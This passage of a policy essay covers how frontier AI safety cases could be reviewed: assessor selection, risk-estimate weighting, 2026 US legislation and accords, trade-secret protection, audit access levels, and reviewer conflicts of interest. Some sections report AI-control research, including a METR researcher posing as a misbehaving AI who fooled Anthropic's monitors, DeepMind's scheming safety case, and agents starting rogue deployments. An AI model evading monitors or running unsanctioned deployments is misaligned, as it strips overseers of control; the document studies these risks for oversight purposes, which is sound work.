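The state can prevent most of this by choosing the assessor itself, or by making one assessor's refusal binding on all the others. It can also re-examine a sample of accepted cases and withdraw licences from assessors that were too generous. These remedies all give power back to the public authority, so private approval disperses power less than it appears to. An administration that wanted to favour one company could license assessors who liked that company.

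A single public body has no competitors offering easier approval, but it may be lenient for other reasons, for example because the president wants to stay ahead of China. The most defensible arrangement is probably to have private organisations examine the case and a public official decide, with the official required to publish reasons for departing from their advice. Ball's worry about concentrated power would remain, but abuse of that power would be easier to see because the official would have to override a named assessor in public.

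### State laws on outside auditors

American states have started to bring in outside auditors, mostly to check companies rather than to give them permission. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Amodei lists the law, Senate Bill 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. An annual audit can show whether a company has been following the rules, but it makes a poor hold point because it isn't tied to any step in development, and a company may release several models between audits.

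The 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage caused by a certified model. The 2025 version of California's Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It wouldn't make a model's release depend on an auditor's approval. Later amendments may have changed either bill.

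SB 813 would keep certification voluntary but reward it with legal protection. That reward would also strengthen companies' incentive to look for a lenient certifier. A company that expected its next model to bring in billions of dollars might still skip certification and accept the risk of lawsuits. California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and doesn't offer legal protection in exchange for certification.

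### Combining several estimates

Under the AI Futures Project's monthly risk limit, several assessors would each estimate the risk. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company.

Suppose that three assessors put a company's risk of causing an AI takeover at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.5% a month, and that their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The official figure is

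0.4 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 0.98%.

The company meets a limit of 1%. If the three assessors had equal weights, the average would be 3.7% ÷ 3, or about 1.23%, and the company would fail even though no assessor had changed their opinion. If the first two assessors have equal weights, the case passes as long as the most worried assessor has less than about 21% of the total weight. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the case without pressuring any assessor.

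Using the same weights for every company rules out the crudest favouritism but not all of it, because assessors may disagree about which company is the dangerous one. Suppose the estimates for a second company are the first company's in reverse order, with 2.5% from the first assessor, 0.8% from the second and 0.4% from the third. With equal weights, both companies would be at 1.23% and fail. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the second company would be at 1.40% and fail, while its rival would pass. An official who knew the assessors' views could therefore choose weights that looked neutral but helped one company.

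Fixing the weights before the estimates arrive is a safeguard only for the first month, because afterwards everybody knows roughly where each assessor stands. Equal weights are the safest choice unless there is good evidence that some assessors are more accurate, and there can be no track record for predicting takeovers. The government could instead score assessors on predictions that can be checked, such as how well a company's next model will perform on a hacking test. Someone who predicts test results well may still be a poor judge of the chance of takeover, so assessors' accuracy on these predictions should probably change the weights only a little.

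The averaging method matters as much as the weights. The same three estimates give four possible answers:

- The equal-weight average is 1.23%, so the case fails.
- The median, or middle estimate, is 0.8%, so the case passes.
- The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 0.93%, so the case passes.
- The highest estimate is 2.5%, so the case fails.

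An ordinary average gives more influence to pessimists. If the most worried assessor raised their estimate from 2.5% to 20%, the average would rise to about 7%. The most relaxed assessor could lower it by only 0.13 percentage points, by going from 0.4% to zero. Someone who wanted the company to fail could exploit this by exaggerating the risk. The median resists exaggeration in either direction, but using it means ignoring a lone assessor who has found a hazard the others missed, and that assessor may be the most useful person in a safety case review.

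For that reason the approval body should look at the disagreement before it does any arithmetic. Here the highest estimate is more than six times the lowest. The assessors could first file their estimates separately, as ONR asks its senior reviewers to do, then read one another's reasons and revise. If the assessor with the highest estimate knows about an unmonitored route out of the data centre, the others ought to raise theirs. If the difference comes from a general view about how hard AI is to control, they probably won't, and the body will know that its decision depends on that view.

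The AI Futures Project's design also can't work without quantitative estimates of risk, which outside reviewers have not been producing. The project notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, an outside assessment for which several companies shared information, contains none.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

No federal approval body existed. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would have required independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but Tam reported in November that none had become law. Amodei's agency would need an act of Congress, and the White House was unsympathetic. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral.

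An industry-funded body looked more likely in July, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. Hassabis had wanted his version operating by the end of the year. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing Bessent's plan in July, but by October Bessent was calling on the industry to police itself, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

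The administration settled on a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. The company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure problems are fixed. The decision stays inside the company, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

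On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because each company hires its own auditor, the current accord does not stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

The accord could still become more like Hassabis's plan. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the White House's AI task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Bloomberg reported in early October that the task force had 120 days to assess the risks and the government's responsibilities, so its report should be ready around the start of February 2027.

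Congress may prefer compulsory review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were already pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper has made "robust third-party evaluation requirements" a priority. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Hickenlooper's and Cruz's remarks appear in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

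The president is the main obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that might hold the industry back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on the seat totals that Lau and colleagues give.

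## How trade secrets are protected during review

Even the short sketch of a chatbot safety case by Buhl and colleagues discloses where the model's training text came from and how much computation training used (10^26 operations). A real safety case would disclose much more. If companies expect leaks, they will write down as little as possible, and reviewers will have to judge an argument without much of its evidence.

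### What a safety case can give away

| Part of the case | What a reader could learn | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Which techniques worked, and which expensive ones failed | Rivals and foreign states with their own AI programmes |
| Architecture | How to get the same performance from less computing power | Rivals and foreign states |
| Training data | Where the company found good data and how it filtered it | Rivals |
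| Compute use | How large the next model will be and roughly when to expect it | Rivals and investors |
| Security weaknesses | How to reach the model's weights | Foreign states and criminals |
| Safeguards | Which prompts get past the filters, and what the monitors miss | Anyone who wants to misuse the model |
| Unreleased capabilities | What the model can do before others have prepared for it | Rivals, foreign states and attackers |

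These secrets need protection for different lengths of time, and leaking them harms different people. A leaked training method costs the company money, but other companies may work it out for themselves within a year or two. A security weakness matters only until the company fixes it, but until then a thief could use it to steal the model and put everyone at risk. Some test records may never be safe to publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of transcripts that contain information about specific pathogens.

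Reviewers can also discover undisclosed secrets. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and its last step always uses the same linear formula to turn a list of 8,000 numbers into a score for each token. An evaluator who collects 10,000 sets of scores will find that only about 8,000 are independent and that the rest are combinations of those. The evaluator then knows the model's width, which is part of its architecture.

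Evaluators may also need a version of the model without its safety training, to see the worst it could do. A dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks and abuse by evaluators unlikely, and think precautions from other industries can probably control the risk. They also warn that someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally pass on know-how, even without taking a job at a rival.

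### What reviewers can check at each level of access

Reviewers who see only public documents can still test a safety case's reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people did this for Google DeepMind's case about scheming, working about a day a week for three months. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, partly because human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers countered with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as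 a minimum for severe harm, but their objection still holds because the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

The reviewers had much more trouble with the facts. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

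At the next level, the company lets reviewers query the model and answers some of their questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this limited assurance, the lowest of its four levels. In a few weeks, reviewers can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they have to take most of the company's statements on trust. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful mainly because giving a false one would require someone to lie. Time is also short at this level. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week, but under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

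A review that provides moderate assurance takes months. Reviewers read the unredacted safety case, inspect parts of the model's internal workings, see samples of training logs and interview staff. They also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This exposes careless work and cherry-picked results, though a company could still hide a whole training run. An approval body would need at least this level of assurance to accept a safety case, because at any lower level it would have to take the company's word for much of the evidence.

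High assurance gives reviewers continuous access and the right to look into anything. The AI Futures Project's proposed monthly risk estimates would need roughly this kind of access, and METR has tried something close to it on a small scale. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR takes this as a sign that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Reviewers would have struggled to learn from documents either that the monitors could be beaten or that reading the notes would have exposed the attempt.

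At the highest level, reviewers assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, so they use tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips, surprise inspections and several independent teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* judged this infeasible in January 2026 but estimated that it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited review and several million dollars a year for either of the top two levels.

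Reviewers need different levels of access for different claims. In the imaginary coding model's safety case, outside specialists could check the list of hazards on paper, and biologists could test the model for weapons knowledge through an ordinary connection with the filters switched off. But checking the claim that the model cannot attack outside computers requires somebody to go into the company and examine its network. If the law gives each reviewer only the access needed for the claim they are checking, fewer people will see the most valuable secrets.

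### What the law protects

The U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders are dismissed and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The same chapter of the U.S. Code allows up to ten years in prison for leaking market-sensitive crop information before its release date. A leaked safety case could do far more harm than a leaked harvest forecast, so Congress would have reason to set a higher penalty.

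The bigger weakness is that the act covers only federal officers and employees, private-sector staff on assignment to a federal agency, and a few others. It would usually not cover an assessor at an independent organisation or a state official. Prosecutors also have to prove that the person knew the information was confidential, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, so an accidental slip is not a crime. The act punishes disclosure, so an official who used a secret without telling anyone might not break it.

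Journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing information a company was required to submit would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper sought individual shops' yearly sales under the food stamp programme from the agriculture department. The Supreme Court sided with the shops and overturned more than forty years of precedent. It held that the exemption applies at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

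The court did not define a sufficient assurance, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* explains that the department's guidance does not currently require one at the time of submission. Harm still matters, however, because since 2016 agencies have generally had to show that they can foresee harm from a release. In a ruling hosted by Justia, a federal court called the relation between that rule and the 2019 decision a novel issue. A law requiring safety cases could avoid this dispute by explicitly exempting their sensitive parts from release.

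The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so the public would have no right to request files from a private approval body like the one Hassabis proposes. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't normally bind the body's staff. Congress would have to write both the duty of secrecy and the duty to publish into the law that created the body.

The government may also have to pay for secrets it discloses. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, the government was legally bound to keep this data secret if the company marked it as a trade secret. Congress then changed the law to allow disclosure of health and safety data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires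 compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. It also had no claim for data from before 1972, because the government had not expressly promised secrecy then, and the court did not regard the Trade Secrets Act as such a promise.

Congress should therefore decide what it will publish before the first safety case arrives. If it promises complete secrecy and later allows disclosure, it may owe compensation for some of the most valuable information in the industry. Stating the terms in advance helps, but a court may still strike down a disclosure law. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. AI companies would surely cite that decision if a law required them to publish their training methods.

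Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later break-in. But if the approval body reviews a single safety case that grows over several hold points, as nuclear regulators do, it will need the earlier versions for years.

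### How the FDA keeps rivals' secrets apart

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely reads confidential applications from rival firms, which contain formulas, manufacturing processes and the results of failed experiments. Drug law forbids people who obtain trade secrets through the FDA's work from revealing them to outsiders or using them for their own advantage. An AI law could copy the second prohibition, which covers officials who profit from a secret without revealing it.

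The FDA normally won't confirm that it has received an application for an unapproved drug unless the company has made this public. After approval, it publishes its reviewers' assessments with the trade secrets removed, so outside scientists can criticise the reasoning without learning how to make the drug. Until 2025 it kept most refusal letters secret, and companies could choose what to tell investors about them. It then began publishing large numbers of these letters, also with redactions.

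The FDA's "master file" procedure would be especially useful for AI. A company that supplies a drug ingredient can send the details of its process directly to the FDA. The drug maker submits a letter that allows the FDA to consult the file, but the drug maker never sees the contents. A frontier developer may also depend on a chip maker, a cloud provider and an outside monitoring firm, each with trade secrets. These suppliers could file directly with the approval body, and the developer's safety case could refer to their files.

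Drug companies have less to lose from a leak than AI companies do, because patents usually protect a new molecule even after everyone knows its structure. AI companies keep many of their training methods secret instead of patenting them, so a rival could start using a leaked method the same day. Reviewers can also give away secrets through their questions, for example by asking one company whether it has considered an unusual solution they saw at another.

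For some safety problems, the hint would be a good thing. Suppose reviewers learn from one company's case that a common type of monitor has a serious flaw, and they know that a rival uses the same type. Under strict secrecy, they could not warn the rival before it deployed the monitor. The law should let the approval body warn the other companies about the flaw without saying who discovered it, and companies should know in advance that it will do so.

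### Premises, separate teams and redactions

The simplest precaution is for the company to keep the documents and have assessors read them in a secure room on site, or on a monitored laptop with an account that expires when the review ends. The company can record which files each person opens. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that letting outsiders in may create new security risks, but that reviewers may also find weaknesses the company has missed.

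Assessors need secrecy too, because a company that sees their tests can train its next model to pass them. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that a company may want to watch assessors to make sure they stay within the agreed limits and handle information securely. One compromise is a tamper-proof record of what the assessors do, which the company can open only if an arbiter finds good reason to suspect a breach.

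An organisation that reviews several companies can keep its teams separate. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's software. New employees practise keeping secrets through mock questioning. METR also lists easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" can help people work out by elimination which models METR can access.

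An approval body couldn't keep its teams completely apart, because someone has to make sure they apply the same standard. Senior officials could compare the teams' conclusions and the strength of the evidence behind them without reading the training methods. There is a precedent in mergers, where a "clean team" may study both companies' confidential records but takes no part in business decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

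A third party can also keep the evidence to itself and pass on only its findings. For example, a security firm might try to steal a dummy file from the company's servers and tell the approval body whether it succeeded. This works well for questions with a fairly clear answer, but less well for judging whether a whole safety argument is convincing, because the approval body would have to accept the third party's judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

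The public usually gets a redacted version. It matters who chooses the redactions, because a company will be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret. The AI Futures Project's proposal for compulsory safety research would make companies publish their results and code, with some exceptions. Researchers could ask outside auditors to allow more redactions, and the auditors would see the full records before deciding. The same arrangement would work for safety cases. The company would propose redactions, the assessor would rule on them, and the public version would state the subject of each missing passage.

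Companies will sometimes refuse to show evidence even to an assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do. This is easy to justify under a safety-case rule because the company carries the burden of proof, and a claim remains unproven if nobody may examine the evidence for it.

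### Enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and AI auditors

Engineers are also trying to let reviewers check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. The most practical method so far is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while a program works on it. The company loads its model, the assessor loads the tests, and the enclave releases only the scores. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, so both sides can check that this is the program they agreed on.

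*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the non-profit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Today an enclave can show that an agreed program ran on genuine hardware and produced a certain result, if nobody has broken the chip's security. It can't show that the company loaded the model its customers use unless somebody compares the two. Charnock and colleagues add that the process is inconvenient because all the parties have to be online at the same time.

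A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs a test and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported answers. The assessor can verify this without learning the weights. In a simple version, the assessor makes a series of random checks, each of which a false claim has an even chance of surviving. The chance of surviving 40 is

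2^−40 ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion.

These proofs show only that a calculation was done correctly. The company could prove beyond reasonable doubt that its model scored 3% on a hacking test, even if the test was too easy to matter or the model performed below its ability. The proofs also take much more computing than the calculations they verify. Researchers have built them for some machine-learning tasks, but Charnock and colleagues say they probably need to become more efficient at large scale before anyone can use them reliably. For now they are better suited to checking narrow facts, such as whether a file has changed since the review, than to checking a whole frontier model.

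AI auditors could in principle handle the broader questions. An AI system would read the company's secret records inside a sealed computer, answer the assessor's questions, and then lose its memory of them. This would solve one problem with human reviewers, who can't forget what they have read. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a modest version in which an AI system summarises or analyses information too sensitive to share directly.

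It is hard to prove that the reviewing program's memory was erased, since somebody could have copied it first. A secure enclave could help by showing that the program had no way to save or send anything except its answers. Those answers can also reveal secrets. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, and twenty questions with four possible answers each reveal at most 40 bits. A 500-word report can contain several thousand bits, enough to list the main settings of a training run. The assessor therefore has to choose between protecting secrets by giving no explanation and giving a useful explanation that may reveal them.

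It is also unclear how far to trust the AI auditor's judgement. The company writes the records, so it could phrase them to mislead an AI reader or hide instructions in them. If the auditor is the company's own model, it may share the faults it is looking for. If it is a rival's model, the company will want proof that no information reaches the rival. An AI auditor can already help people search millions of log entries for things to examine. But nobody can yet prove that it would notice a well-hidden problem, so its approval shouldn't count for much on its own.

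### METR's trial with four rivals

For now, assessors have to rely mostly on contracts and careful people. METR did this with four competitors at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of development.

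METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, published on 19 May. The companies received a draft a week earlier and could comment, but their agreements gave them no right to approve the final text. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

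Some of the secrets directly supported that conclusion. The companies gave METR information about their models' architecture, which METR used to establish that the most capable models could not do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out. A monitor that reads the written reasoning therefore has a good chance of catching a complicated plot. METR could publish this general finding, which matters a great deal for safety and is of very little use to a competitor, without publishing the designs.

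The trial also shows how much a reviewer has to give up when companies take part voluntarily. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to them. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR discloses all this and says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions.

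These concessions may have been reasonable in exchange for information that no outsider had seen before. They would be unacceptable in a review required by law, because a company that expected a bad result could leave. Anonymity also offers little protection in such a small group. When a report attributes something to an unnamed participant, each of the other three companies can rule itself out and guess among the remaining three. A law could remove the option to withdraw and give the assessor the final say on redactions, but participants would still be easy to identify in a group of four.

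### What the public needs to see

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how companies should disclose the results of outside assessments. The strongest reason for secrecy is that publication could help someone steal a model or get round its safeguards. Engineers may also admit more doubts in a document that only an assessor will read, and an approval body would accept secrecy to get a more honest safety case.

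But secrecy can also hide a bad argument, and reviewers with full access can share the company's blind spots, as the reviewers of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. Outsiders could review DeepMind's safety case only because DeepMind had published it. Most of the information they complained was missing had little to do with trade secrets and would be of almost no use to a rival: what DeepMind meant by severe harm, which employees would use the model, and what would make the safety case invalid.

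A law could require companies to publish a safety case's claims, definitions, list of hazards and overall argument structure, while letting them keep training methods and the details of safeguards private. Companies could usually publish test results too, without the test questions. Disclosure of security weaknesses could follow the custom in computer security, where whoever finds a weakness tells the company first and publishes after it has had time to fix the problem. Kierans and colleagues consider this practice, called coordinated disclosure, a useful model for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator also publish guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits of its own work.

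Anthropic's heaviest redactions to METR's evidence concerned the speed of automated research. This information is harder to deal with because it is both a commercial secret and one of the facts the public most needs to know. A company has some reason to hide its exact productivity figures from rivals, but much less reason to hide whether it has crossed a safety threshold. The assessor should be free to publish its verdict on the threshold even if the company objects.

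Even then, outsiders would have to trust that the secret part of the case supported the public part. The approval body could let a second group of assessors, with no role in the original decision, read a random sample of complete cases each year. They would report publicly on whether the redactions were justified and whether the published summaries were fair. A few more people would see the secrets, but the approval body would expect some of its work to be checked eventually.

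## Who the reviewers are and how they stay neutral

An approval body needs enough qualified assessors for a first review before it can have a second group check the work. Few people are qualified, and many of those who don't work for the companies under review used to work for them or own their shares. The organisations that already review AI companies recruit from the same pool. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, an early research leader at the UK's AI Security Institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such organisations are useful largely because of this experience. If a law excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, most of the remaining reviewers would be neutral but unable to follow the argument in a safety case.

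### Where reviewers could come from

Government institutes can test models against classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and they don't have to win clients. Their conflict of interest is political, because ministers can change what an institute is for and who runs it. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the staff may have been just as careful afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that the American centre would soon have a new director.

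Non-profit evaluators have the most experience of reviewing frontier companies from the inside, but companies can withdraw their access, and funding is also a weak point. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks who will pay for this work and thinks it needs a viable business model. Some assessors are ordinary businesses, which the companies they review could try to buy. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying one of its assessors, the AI research company Goodfire, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, to its credit, but the possibility of a sale gives an assessor a reason to stay friendly with the company under review.

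Federally funded research centres are private organisations that work almost entirely for the US government. They include MITRE and the laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons. Federal rules give them unusual access to confidential data and in return require them to avoid conflicts of interest. They know a lot about weapons and computer security, but less about how a developer trains its newest model. They also depend on the agency that sponsors them, and several national laboratories have partnerships with AI companies.

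Tenured professors can annoy a developer without risking their jobs, but their students may hope to work there, and their department may rely on the company for computing power. Few academics can spend four months at a company in the middle of a teaching year, so universities are probably a better source of part-time specialists than of lead reviewers.

The AI Futures Project also lists representatives of other AI companies as possible auditors. An engineer on secondment from a rival would know the current methods and where people take shortcuts. But the engineer's employer would gain time to catch up if the case were refused, and the engineer would see the many trade secrets in the file. The engineer could also be too lenient, since a company whose own case is due soon may prefer lenient reviews for everyone. Rivals' engineers could safely suggest questions and criticise the published part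 of a case, as long as they had no vote and no access to the rest.

Every source of reviewers has a conflict of interest, so the approval body should draw each team from several sources. If a team is all non-profit staff who need continued access to the companies, its members can all make the same mistake, much as the reviewers of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did.

### Shares, job offers and old contracts

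Suppose a reviewer used to work for a developer and still owns $2 million of its shares. If refusing the developer's safety case would cut the share price by 5%, the refusal would cost the reviewer $100,000. Owning shares in a rival would create the opposite incentive, so a ban on reviewers owning shares has to cover every frontier developer, and probably their main suppliers and investors too. Reviewers should still be allowed to own broad index funds, because almost any American pension now holds shares in Nvidia and Microsoft.

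Federal officials generally commit a crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own holdings. They can sell the holdings, and can defer the tax on the gain if ethics officials certify that the sale is necessary. Neither the ban nor the tax relief covers assessors at private organisations, so Congress would have to extend both to them. Selling can also be difficult while a developer is privately owned and controls who may buy its shares. Reviewers who can't sell could give the shares away or stay out of cases that could affect the shares' value.

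Former employees of a developer may have signed contracts that limit what they can say. In 2024 OpenAI released many former staff from agreements not to criticise the company, after reports that people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. An approval body should ask for a written release from such contracts before it hires them.

A reviewer may also go easy on a company in the hope of working there. American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they recently supervised until a year has passed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its rules for outside assessors. Paying reviewers during the waiting period is fair but expensive. Someone who reviews for two years and then waits for one on full pay costs the approval body three years' salary for two years' work. Without that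 pay, a year away from frontier AI work would put off many of the people the body most needs.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Rules about individuals can't do much if the company still picks and pays the reviewer. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

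Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. These safeguards did not work very well. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements, so at least some auditors were presumably not taking them. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

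The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for an audit by a private firm in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
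- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the typical case they came ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Toward the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a drop of 80%. They also reported readings that were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher (a unit based on how widely readings vary).

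The plants then became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey of 408 plants, based on 2,953 samples, found that average pollution at plants under the new rules had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

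Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and got the same result. The firms reported differently under the new rules, so the rules hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. They also explain why the changes depend on each other. If only the fee were raised, auditors could take it and still accept a bribe. Repeat checks alone would do little while plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

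### What an AI regulator can take from it

The old Gujarat rules limited how long an auditor could serve one client, as many proposals for neutral auditing do, and the auditors still misreported. An auditor who has to leave after three years needs a reputation for leniency to find the next client. So an AI rule should first have someone other than the developer hire the reviewers, then add rotation mainly to prevent friendships between reviewers and developers. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings, a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

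A common fund would be easy to copy. Each developer could pay a levy based on its revenue or computing power, and the approval body would pay assessors a fixed fee from the fund. The fee has to be high enough to cover a proper review, since an underpaid assessor of a frontier model can also repeat the company's claims without checking them.

Random assignment is harder with so few assessors. If only one organisation can judge biological risks, the approval body can't choose an organisation at random. It could still draw individual team members at random from everyone who has the right skills and no conflict of interest, and give the company no say beyond a security check.

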